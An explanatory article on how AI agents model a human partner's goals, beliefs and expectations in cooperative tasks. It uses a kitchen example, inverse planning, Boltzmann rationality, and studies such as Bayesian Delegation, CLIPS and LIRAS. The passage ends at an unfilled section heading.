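# How AI agents model human goals, attention and expectations in cooperative tasks

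## What an agent needs to know about its human partner

Partner modelling is the area of artificial intelligence research that studies how an agent represents the person it works with. An agent here is a program, or a robot controlled by one, that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. When it shares a task with a person, the right action usually depends on what the person will do next. That depends on what the person wants, knows, has noticed and expects the agent to do, none of which the agent can observe directly. A partner model is the agent's approximate representation of these things.

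A task is cooperative when both parties pursue the same outcome and each one's best action depends on what the other does. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, a study of a robot and a simulated human doing household chores, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) distinguish collaboration, the joint pursuit of the task, from coordination. Coordination means handling dependencies along the way, such as by avoiding duplicated work and timing actions to fit together. Partners can share a goal and still coordinate badly, for example when both go to fetch the same plate.

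### One kitchen, four gaps

Suppose a person and a household robot are cooking dinner together. The robot is there to help make the dish the person has in mind, but it does not know whether that is soup or salad. While the person was out of the room, the robot moved the onions from the counter to a cupboard, and the person still believes they are on the counter. A pot of water is boiling over behind the person, who has not seen it. The person assumes the robot will stay at the sink and is about to carry a hot pan through the space behind it.

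In the first case, the robot doesn't know the person's goal. In the others, it knows something the person doesn't, and it can help only if it works out that they don't know it. The person needs to be told where the onions are, because a glance at the counter would show only that they are gone. The person only needs to glance at the pot. With the hot pan, the robot can stay where it is or warn the person before it moves.

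These estimates also depend on one another. Suppose the person reaches for the bare patch of counter where the onions used to be. A robot that tracked only goals could not explain the reach, because nothing is there. A robot that also tracked the person's outdated belief could interpret the reach as a search for onions, and so as mild evidence that the person wants to make soup. The four gaps are not a complete list of what might matter. The person's abilities matter too, and a robot that knows its partner chops slowly might take over the chopping.

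### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute mental states to others. They called it a theory because nobody observes mental states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short films of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the film in which the actor had to unload cement blocks from a box.

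Premack and Woodruff wanted to conclude that Sarah attributed both a purpose and some knowledge to the actor, but they conceded that this first experiment could not rule out other explanations. In one, which they called empathy, Sarah put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. That requires attributing a purpose to the actor, but no view about what the actor knows. Engineers have built the same shortcut into machines. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) lists, among the simplest techniques, predicting a partner's action from the agent's own policy, and notes that this presumes equal capabilities and shared conventions. In the kitchen example, a robot using this technique would wrongly predict that its partner will go to the cupboard for onions, because that is where the robot itself would go.

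Twenty years later, Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, saw no substantial progress on the question about chimpanzees, in contrast to research on children. In a standard test for children, which has the same structure as the onion problem, one character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and a second character moves it. Robotics researchers drew on the work on human development. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) identifies a 2002 paper by Brian Scassellati, on a theory of mind for a humanoid robot, as the first systematic attempt to bring such models into robotics.

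Philosophers have asked what turns two people's separate actions into something they do together. Michael Bratman's 1992 account of shared cooperative activity names three features, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together. According to Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, they lack interlocking intentions, in which each intends that they do the thing together, partly by way of the other's intention and through sub-plans that mesh. Bratman offers these as sufficient conditions and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. That seems to leave room for a robot partner whose internal workings are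 nothing like human intention.

Artificial intelligence researchers reached similar ideas by studying dialogue. In *Plans for Discourse*, Grosz and Sidner (1988) objected that earlier programs for recognising plans gave one party all the desires and left the other to infer and serve them. They proposed shared plans instead, which two parties build together from incomplete knowledge of each other. Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed the theory further in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*. In their example, Kate makes an appetiser, Dan makes lasagne and they make dessert together. To have a collaborative plan, they must agree on at least a partial recipe for the whole task, and each must intend both the whole task and the other's part to succeed. Kate need not know how Dan makes lasagne, but she does need to know whether he will want the only pan when she does. An agent's model of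 its partner can therefore be sparse, provided it is detailed where their plans interact.

### The formal tools

Most of the research expresses these ideas in terms of probability and optimisation, usually starting from the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) defines it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ, b₀). S is the set of states, where a state describes everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as where the onions are and how full the pot is. A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. R is the reward, a number that scores what happened. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and b₀ gives the probabilities of the possible starting states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving the process means finding a policy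 that collects the most discounted reward on average.

A second party complicates this. In the version that Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, use, each of two agents has its own actions and its own observations, while one reward function covers both. That shared reward is the formal counterpart of a shared goal. The partner follows a policy that depends on hidden traits, written z, which the first agent never sees. In the kitchen, z could include the choice of soup or salad. (A family of models called assistance games puts the unknown in the reward itself, which only the human knows.)

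When an agent receives observations instead of the full state, the standard model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent acts on a belief, which gives a probability for each possible state based on everything it has observed and done so far, and it updates this belief using Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot starts at even odds between soup and salad, and the person peels a potato. Say a soup-maker would do this with probability 0.8 at this point and a salad-maker with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior probability by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for soup and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for salad. Rescaling these to sum to one gives soup a probability of 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. If the person next takes out a lettuce, with probability 0.05 for soup and 0.6 for salad, the probability of soup drops to 0.40. The likelihoods are the difficult part to obtain,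 and one way to get them is inverse planning, which evaluates how well each goal would explain the action.

A best response is the action or policy with the highest expected reward, given what the other party does. Suppose fetching stock from the cellar saves five minutes if dinner is soup and wastes two if it is salad, while rinsing vegetables at the sink saves three either way. After the potato, fetching stock saves about 4.2 minutes on average, which is more than rinsing does. After the lettuce, it saves only 0.8 on average, so the robot should stay at the sink.

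People often change their behaviour in response to the robot, which that calculation does not account for. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot car in the middle lane, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes ahead. Its best move was to merge left in front of a human driver, which worked only if the driver made room. The robot therefore had to score each plan by how it predicted the driver would respond. The kitchen robot has to do the same whenever it leaves the sink.

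### Partner model, simulated partner, second-order model

In this literature, "human model" can mean either a partner model or a simulated partner. A partner model is part of the agent, which uses it to choose actions. A simulated partner is a program that stands in for the human while researchers train or test the agent. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses a typical simulated partner, a network trained to imitate recorded play between people and then kept fixed for testing. The paper also reports a separate, later study with real players. Good results with a simulated partner are evidence about people only to the extent that the program behaves like them, which is easy to forget when a paper calls the program "the human".

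A second-order model is the part of the partner model that estimates what the person believes about the agent. In the kitchen, it includes "the person thinks I will stay at the sink" but not "the person thinks the onions are on the counter." Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, illustrate the idea with people who walk past a robotic arm as it packs a box. Someone confident that the arm will keep to the box passes close by, while someone less sure keeps farther away. Both have the same destination, so the difference in their paths indicates something about how each of them sees the robot.

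To test this, Brooks and Szafir had 102 participants steer an avatar across a grid past a virtual agent that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased them. Participants knew which behaviour to expect. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to infer participants' picture of the agent from their moves, assuming that people more often choose actions with higher expected reward. The inference was noisy but recovered some information. More recently, *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) used such estimates during an interaction, with a learner that tracks its teacher's mistaken beliefs about what it knows and gives feedback to correct for them. In an in-person study, the teachers' actions became significantly more informative.

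The nesting can in principle go further, since the person may have a view about the robot's view of them. Premack and Woodruff suggest that people become uncomfortable at about four steps. Designers usually stop sooner. Swamy and colleagues avoid further nesting by assuming that the human driver could read the robot's plan, which they call a very strong assumption.

### Why every partner model is approximate

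*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning about others whose beliefs, goals, intentions and capabilities are only partly observable as a foundational challenge across the field. Behaviour is loose evidence of these states, because people hesitate, change their minds and reach for the wrong drawer, and two people with the same goal and beliefs may still act differently.

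Even if behaviour were clean, computation would be a limit. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls computing the belief exactly, and the best policy that follows from it, "wildly intractable". Exact computation is possible in small problems. In *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, Westby and Riedl (2022) gave an artificial agent a separate probability distribution for each teammate's beliefs in a five-person detective puzzle, and could compute every one exactly because the puzzle had only five possible answers. A kitchen has far more possibilities. If ten objects could each be in five places, a person could believe any of nearly ten million combinations of locations, before the robot considers what they want or have noticed.

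So designers simplify, and the simplifications are wrong somewhere. Swamy and colleagues state that theory-of-mind models of people will in general be misspecified, but a wrong model can still be useful. In their simulated traffic, the robot often did well with false assumptions about the driver, partly because its mistaken predictions happened to work well with short-range planning. Experiments therefore have to measure a partner model's accuracy and usefulness separately.

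### Building the model in or letting it emerge

Designers must decide whether to give the agent an explicit model of its partner. An explicit model has named parts that the agent consults when it acts, such as the probability that the person's goal is to make soup or a record of where the person last saw the onions. The alternative is to train the agent on the task, so that its network forms whatever representation of the partner helps it earn reward. A black-box predictor falls between these two options. It is a network that forecasts the person's actions without assuming anything about their goals or beliefs.

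In 2019, Swamy and colleagues used a simulated driver to compare an explicit model of the driver, a black-box predictor, and training on reward alone. The explicit model needed the least data when its assumptions about the driver were correct. The black-box predictor could fail to improve even with plenty of data, unless the data came from the right situations. At the time, it was less clear whether training on reward alone would produce a model of the partner.

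Mon-Williams and colleagues found that an agent can learn to represent its partner without being designed to do so. They trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, on a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players make soup in a shared kitchen. The simulated partners differed in how fast they handled ingredients and how fast they served. The agent could tell its partner which job to do, and it was trained only on reward from the task. A simple linear classifier could read the partner's speeds from the network's memory, and its accuracy rose as the episode went on. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and output recovered. The representation was much weaker in agents that could not direct their partner, weaker even than in agents that had trained with only one partner.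 An agent seems to learn about its partner to the extent that it can use what it learns. However, the partners varied only in speed or, in a further experiment, in how often they acted at random. Both traits are far simpler than a false belief, and no human took part.

Explicitly modelling a partner can hurt performance. Szlatincsán and colleagues had language models control both the robot and the simulated human in household tasks, and in some conditions told each model to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. The instruction lowered the success rate in fifteen of sixteen pairings of model and information condition. Letting the agents see what their partner was doing helped, mainly by reducing wasted effort. The lower success rates are evidence against making language models predict at every step when they have not been trained to, but they are less informative about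 a model of the partner that an agent maintains and corrects over a whole task.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend maintaining a model of that kind. A language model suggests interpretations of what the person says and does, and a separate explicit structure records each hypothesis about the person with its evidence, uncertainty and history. Such structures used to require a lot of hand engineering, which language models may now reduce, though their suggestions still need checking. The main advantage is that people can inspect the result. If the robot has wrongly settled on the soup hypothesis, they can find the error in the explicit record, whereas researchers would have to build a probe to get the same information from a trained network.

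## Inferring a person's goal from their actions and words

The kitchen example used assumed values for how likely a soup-maker or a salad-maker would be to peel a potato. A real robot has to estimate these likelihoods, even if it has never watched the person cook. Inverse planning derives them from the assumption that people choose actions that serve their goals.

The agent first lists the goals the person might have. For each one, it works out what somebody with that goal would probably do in the present situation, which is an ordinary planning problem. It then compares these predictions with what the person did, and shifts probability towards the goals that predicted it best. As a formula:

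P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

This is the same Bayes' rule update as before, with ∝ standing for the final rescaling.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed inverse planning as a theory of how people understand one another. The paper contrasted it with methods that estimate P(actions | goal) from large collections of recorded behaviour. A planner needs no such recordings, and it can predict what someone will do in a room that nobody has walked through yet.

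### How reliable is the person?

People fumble and take detours, so the likelihood has to leave some room for actions that do not serve the goal. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better actions exponentially more often than worse ones:

P(action | goal) = exp(β × Q(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a, goal))

Q is the value of an action, meaning the reward the person can expect from taking it and then continuing towards the goal. The sum runs over every available action a. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one.

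Suppose soup and salad are equally likely goals at first, and the person reaches for the pot. Reaching for the pot is 2 units better than the alternative action if the goal is soup, and 2 units worse if it is salad. With β = 1, someone making soup reaches for the pot with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and someone making salad does so with probability 0.12. The posterior probability of soup is therefore 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. With β = 0.5, the two likelihoods become 0.73 and 0.27, and the posterior falls to 0.73.

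The person did the same thing in both calculations. The odds of soup after one reach are e^(2β), so if β is halved, the robot needs to see two reaches to become as confident as it previously was after one. This can change what the robot does. In the earlier example, fetching stock from the cellar was better than rinsing vegetables only if the probability of soup exceeded about 0.71. At β = 0.5 the probability is just high enough for the robot to go to the cellar, but at β = 0.4 it is too low, so the robot stays at the sink.

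The best-fitting value of β also depends on the model's other assumptions. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a marker moving through a maze towards one of three lettered goals, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. When the marker went around a wall that had a gap, people rated the goal just behind the wall as less likely, since a marker heading there would have gone through the gap. The predictions of a model that assumed a single fixed goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, compared with 0.97 for a model that let the goal change along the way. The fixed-goal model fit best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2.0. The fixed-goal model could account for a change of direction only as noise, so it needed a lower β, which treats the marker's movements as more random. A partner may therefore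 look unreliable to an agent only because the agent's model leaves out the partner's goal or the possibility that it changed.

The simple rule that the marker was heading for whatever it had last moved towards did almost as well in that experiment, with a correlation of 0.96. The rule failed mainly where the latest move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. These correlations measure agreement with human observers of simple mazes, which is far from showing that a machine can infer what a cook is trying to do.

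### Which part of the job has the partner taken?

When two people cook together, they often know what dish they are making but not who is doing what. *Too Many Cooks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adapted inverse planning to this case with an algorithm called Bayesian Delegation. Its hypotheses are the possible allocations of agents to subtasks. With two agents and two subtasks there are four, because the agents can split the subtasks in two ways or work together on either one. The prior excludes subtasks that nobody can start yet and favours those that are quick to finish. Each agent updates the probabilities from everyone's moves, using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.3, and then does its own part of the most likely allocation.

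Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm, Bayesian Delegation, in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe modelled on Overcooked. Pairs of agents using it finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 50.4 for pairs that started from uniform priors and 71.1 for pairs in which each agent took whichever subtask it could finish fastest. Pairs that had the same priors as Bayesian Delegation but never updated them took 37.6 steps, and the difference of 2.3 is only about as large as its standard error. With three agents, the gap widened to 34.5 steps against 41.3. For pairs, then, most of the improvement over uniform priors came from sensible expectations about which subtask comes next. Watching the other agents mattered more when there were three.

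All the partners were programs. Sixty people took part as observers, judging from short scenes which subtasks two agents were doing. The algorithm's beliefs matched their judgements more closely than those of the alternatives, but the researchers had tuned β to fit those judgements.

### People who look only a few steps ahead

The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, with big mistakes rarer than small ones, but many human mistakes are systematic. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person on a grid who looks no more than four steps ahead. The person heads for a nearby reward because the only other reward is too far away for them to take into account. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the near reward is worth about as much as the far one, or more, and will then help with the wrong goal.

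A short-sighted person's goal is not necessarily hard to infer. In the same work, when the robot knew which form of irrationality a person had, some forms made inference harder and others made it easier. Assuming Boltzmann rationality regardless of the person's actual form of irrationality harmed inference far more than any of these differences did, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a simulated driving task. This suggests that an agent modeling its partner should estimate the partner's planning horizon along with their goal.

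### Adding what the person says

People who want help usually speak as well as act, and much of what they say is ambiguous out of context. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that treats a person's instructions as evidence about their goal, alongside their actions. In the paper's puzzles, a person wants one of four gems, some of them behind locked doors, and a helper can fetch keys or open doors. The person might ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys.

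CLIPS assumes that the person has a joint plan for themselves and the AI agent. For each candidate goal, it computes such a plan with a Boltzmann distribution over actions, searching only near the current position to save computation. It assumes that the person turns a few salient steps of the plan into a request, and it uses a language model to estimate how probable the person's words are as a phrasing of that request. CLIPS then weights each goal by multiplying this probability by the likelihood of the person's movements. For example, if the person asks for a red key and only one of several fits a plan that also explains where they have been walking, the agent should fetch that one.

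An assistant that reasons in this way can be misled by its own behaviour. If it has stood still so far and treats its inactivity as part of the person's plan, it will conclude that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS therefore updates only on the person's actions and words. Bayesian Delegation includes the agent's own moves in the shared evidence, but this is less of a problem among equal partners than for an assistant waiting to find out what to do.

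On 30 gem puzzles, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both words and actions. It reached 0.55 with words alone and 0.31 with actions alone, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. One hundred people who judged the same kind of puzzle gave the true goal 0.67 on average. The researchers wrote the puzzles so that the words and actions each gave incomplete information, so these results show that CLIPS can combine the two, but not how often people are that ambiguous. When CLIPS acted as an assistant, it helped a simulated partner that followed the kind of plan CLIPS assumed, which gave it an advantage.

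### Language models that build the model or supply the numbers

In most of this earlier work, researchers wrote the rules of the world and the possible goals by hand. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them instead. In this system, called LIRAS, the model translates a description of the situation into a formal specification of what objects there are, what each action does, what the agent might want, and what it can see. The model also converts the video frames into symbols, one grid square at a time. A conventional Bayesian program then does the inverse planning.

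The tests compared LIRAS's ratings with the average ratings people gave the same animations. In one task, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and observers judge both which food the student wants and which trucks the student believes are there. In another, observers use an astronaut's route to judge which terrain is tiring and which packages are worth collecting. The rest were key-and-door puzzles, some with altered rules. The table gives correlations with human judgements for LIRAS, for a version in which the language model wrote the same formal description but then made the judgements itself, and for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

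| Judgement | LIRAS | Without the Bayesian program | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Puzzle with reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Puzzle with a helper | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The middle columns show the benefit of the Bayesian program. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small language model that could describe a situation well enough but could not weigh the evidence in it. The comparison with o3 is less one-sided, since o3 matched or beat LIRAS on some tasks, and it is weak evidence about the much stronger models released since. When keys became reusable, so that one could open several doors, a route that had pointed to one gem became equally good evidence for another. People and LIRAS adjusted to this change, but the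 other models in the comparison did not.

LIRAS works only on grids, and someone has to specify rules such as that agents cannot walk through buildings. It is also scored on how closely its judgments match those of human observers, who can be wrong about what the agent wants. When they are wrong, a helpful robot would do better to disagree with them.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the likelihoods. A person and a robot arm build a small structure from coloured blocks. Each has a private picture of how it should look from their own side, and the finished structure must match both pictures. For every picture the person might have, the language model predicts what someone with that picture would do. A second call scores how compatible these predictions are with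 what the person has done and said, and this score replaces P(actions | goal) in Bayes' rule. The system therefore doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every candidate picture. It has no β, so its assumptions about human reliability are implicit in the language model's scores and are hard to check or adjust.

In a pilot study, five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They finished in an average of 5.2 steps with goal inference and 6.4 with the same language-model planner but no goal inference. The third version used a policy from reinforcement learning, and four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration. Trust ratings averaged 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 after participants used the full system, and 81.1 after they used the version without goal inference. The robot considered only four candidate pictures, always including the right one.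 It updated its beliefs just twice per task, and its belief in the correct picture rose each time. With only five participants, the 1.2-step difference is encouraging at most, but the study shows that the method can run on a physical robot working with a person, which the maze and puzzle experiments did not test.

### Does behaviour reveal goals at all?

The methods described so far choose from a list of candidate goals. Inverse reinforcement learning is more ambitious, because the agent estimates a whole reward function from behaviour, usually from many demonstrations. It particularly interests researchers who want machines to learn human values, but it faces an objection in principle.

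*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which captures what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The person reaching for the pot may want soup and be good at getting it, or may want to avoid soup and be consistently bad at avoiding it.

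The problem appears in the Boltzmann formula, where multiplying both β and every value by −1 leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. In the cooking example, β = −1 describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, so the same reach for the pot gives soup a probability of 0.12. If the robot considers β = 1 and β = −1 equally plausible, its probability for soup stays at 0.5 however many times the person reaches for the pot.

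More data does not help, because the result already assumes that the observer predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation does not settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. By this measure, a person who wants soup and tries to get it is about as simple as one who hates soup and acts against their own wishes, since turning one description into the other takes only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. A realistic account of human planning is probably more complex, because it has to specify hundreds of biases and how strong each one is. That claim is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative arguments, and the whole result depends on measuring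 program length in a "reasonable" language. The mirror-image problem relies on few of these assumptions and is hard to avoid.

### How much do small errors matter?

A model that is roughly right about how people behave can still lead to badly wrong conclusions about what they want. This is a more practical worry than β = −1, which nobody building a kitchen robot would seriously consider.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation while the inferred reward is off by a large fraction of the greatest possible error. Their proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the observer happens to see, which is unlikely to occur by accident. They also proved a limit on the error, under an assumption about how behaviour responds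 to reward. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never turn them towards vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most (2/c) × D, where D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person gets into, and c is larger when the behaviour determines the reward more precisely.

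In simulations with planners who were short-sighted or underestimated chance, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the error in the assumed model of the planner shrank. The researchers also recorded ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many of them crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers then tried to infer the pad's location from how people flew. Their estimate steadily improved as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a program that imitated the ten players.

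Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic in both *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). The later paper finds that very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' reassuring result does not strictly contradict this, because it holds only under their assumption, which they show can fail even in a simple navigation problem. They also set aside cases where several rewards fit the data equally well. Whether real people satisfy the assumption in a given task has to be tested, and one game with a single unknown number is weak evidence. A gap in the model can also bias the inference in a consistent direction. For example, if a person uses a blunt knife because they have not noticed the good one, a robot may infer that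 they prefer the blunt one.

### What an agent can add

Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational that observation alone cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. One is that β is positive. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues added more specific ones, such as that people tend to overvalue the near future, and inferred the strength of this bias along with people's preferences. Modest assumptions like these are probably enough for a robot choosing between soup and salad, but they seem much less adequate for a system meant to learn everything a person values, where the biases and the values are both largely unknown.

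Adding what the person says to the evidence also helps. In the gem puzzles, one sentence from the person raised the probability assigned to their true goal from 0.31 to 0.74. Speech does not refute the objection, because a request is another action, and the mirror-image cook would ask for what they do not want. But it does let the agent replace the doubtful assumption that people plan well with the safer one that people asking for help mostly ask for something they want.

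The agent can also remain uncertain about the person's reliability and average over several values of β. With equal weight on β = 1 and β = 0.5, one reach for the pot gives soup a probability of 0.81, and further actions give the robot evidence about both β and the goal. CLIPS does this with a Gamma distribution over β, which covers only positive values and so rules out a person who systematically acts against their own goal. Averaging over β cannot correct for a goal missing from the robot's list. If the person is boiling water to sterilise jam jars and the list contains only soup and salad, every trip to the pot will make the robot more confident that the goal is soup.

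## Tracking what the person knows and does not know

Inverse planning usually assumes that the person knows where things are in the room, but often they don't, because somebody has moved things while they were away. An agent working with them therefore needs to record both where things are and where the person thinks they are.

### Two records of one kitchen

In the case of the onions, the robot's two records would change as follows.

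| What happens | Where the onions are | Where the person thinks they are |
|---|---|---|
| The person puts the onions on the counter | Counter | Counter |
| The person leaves and the robot moves the onions | Cupboard | Counter |
| The person returns and sees the bare counter | Cupboard | Not on the counter |
| The robot says the onions are in the cupboard | Cupboard | Cupboard |

The record of the kitchen changes whenever something happens there, but the record of the person's beliefs changes only when the person sees the result or hears about it. For the last row, we assume that the person heard the robot and believed it.

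*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses its own camera to keep one map of where it last saw each object and another of where it thinks the person believes each object is. When the person is in view, the robot estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders. It then updates the person's map only for objects that are in their field of view and not behind a wall. If the robot loses sight of the person and later sees them again, it assumes they took a plausible route between the two places and updates their map with the objects they would have passed. These updates come from the robot's own map, so its mistakes carry over to the person's.

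In the main test, a simulated person came home to a house where most objects had been moved, and walked through it with the robot following. The robot estimated where the person thought each object was, with an average error of 0.36 metres. Flaws in the simulator caused errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. Giving the robot perfect object detection didn't help, so its vision was not the main limitation. The simulated person noticed everything in view and updated their beliefs by the same procedure as the robot. Real people overlook things in plain sight, so 0.36 metres is probably a best case. The researchers also ran the system on a physical robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

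*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) proposes a more general version of the two records. It divides the state of the world into a physical part and a mental part. The mental part covers what each person believes, wants, intends, feels and considers acceptable. The system uses both parts to work out what a particular person can observe, predicts the person's action from that observation alone, and then predicts how the action changes both parts.

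### The same walk, two different goals

Suppose the robot also took a lettuce out of the shopping bag while the person was out, and left it on the counter where the onions had been. The person comes back and heads for the counter before they can see what is on it. A robot that assumes people know where everything is would infer that the person wants the lettuce and is making a salad. But if the person still thinks the onions are there, they are more likely to be making soup.

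Suppose a person heads for the counter with probability 0.9 if they think the ingredient they need is there, and 0.1 if they think it is somewhere else. The robot initially considers soup and salad equally likely, and is 80% sure that the person missed both changes. It can then update the probability of each combination of goal and belief, using the same Bayesian calculation as for goals alone.

| Goal | Person's picture of the kitchen | Before the walk | Probability of the walk | After the walk |
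|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Outdated | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Soup | Up to date | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Salad | Outdated | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Salad | Up to date | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.18 |

Soup now has a probability of 0.74. If the robot had assumed the person knew about the changes, it would have given soup only 0.10 after the same walk.

Goal and belief are now linked, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. If the robot hears that dinner is soup, the probability that the person's belief is outdated rises from 0.80 to 0.97. If it hears that dinner is salad, the probability falls to 0.31, because a person making salad would have had little reason to go to the counter unless they knew about the lettuce.

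*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of joint inference to explain how people judge what others want and believe. In one of its animations, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the other side, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 people who rated this scene mostly thought he wanted Mexican food and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so an observer who considers only the trucks present can't explain the detour.

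The model infers the student's beliefs B, desires D and percepts P (what he sees), along with the situation S, from his action A:

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

B₀ is what the person believed before looking, and B₁ is what he believed afterwards. Read from right to left, the equation starts with the observer's prior probabilities for the person's beliefs, his desires and the situation. The next two factors describe what the person would see from where he stands and how that would change his beliefs. The last factor is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would act as he did, calculated with the Boltzmann formula.

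Baker and colleagues compared the full model with TrueBelief, a version in which the student always knows where the trucks are. TrueBelief could not account for people's joint judgements about what he wanted, believed and saw. An observer can also use the full model to work out where the trucks are from what the student does. If he goes behind the building and doesn't come back, an observer who can't see that side can infer that there is a truck there and that he likes it better than the Korean one. A household robot could similarly learn about a room it has not visited by watching how people act.

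### Knowing what the other knows

Suppose the robot says that the onions are in the cupboard while a noisy extractor fan is running. If the person answers "thanks", the robot can conclude that they know where the onions are. If they don't answer, it may need to repeat the message.

Logicians write K_a(φ) for "a knows that φ", and the operator can be nested. K_robot(K_person(onions in cupboard)) means that the robot knows that the person knows the onions are in the cupboard. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this notation to write cooperative tasks for AI agents. In these tasks, an agent knows a fact once it has observed it or received it in a message.

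One method checks whether a goal containing nested knowledge is achievable by converting it into an ordinary planning problem. It adds steps in which an agent learns a fact by observing it, and steps in which an agent informs another and uses up one of its messages. Suppose agent 0 has to know that agent 1 knows that a bowl is on the table. In one valid plan, agent 1 puts the bowl there and sees it, sends a message saying where it is, and then sends a second message saying that it knows this. People would usually need only the first message, because if you tell someone where the bowl is, they can infer that you know.

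The operator can express that the person does not know the onions are in the cupboard, but not that they think the onions are on the counter. The robot still needs the separate record of the person's beliefs to predict where they will walk.

### When a false belief is worth correcting

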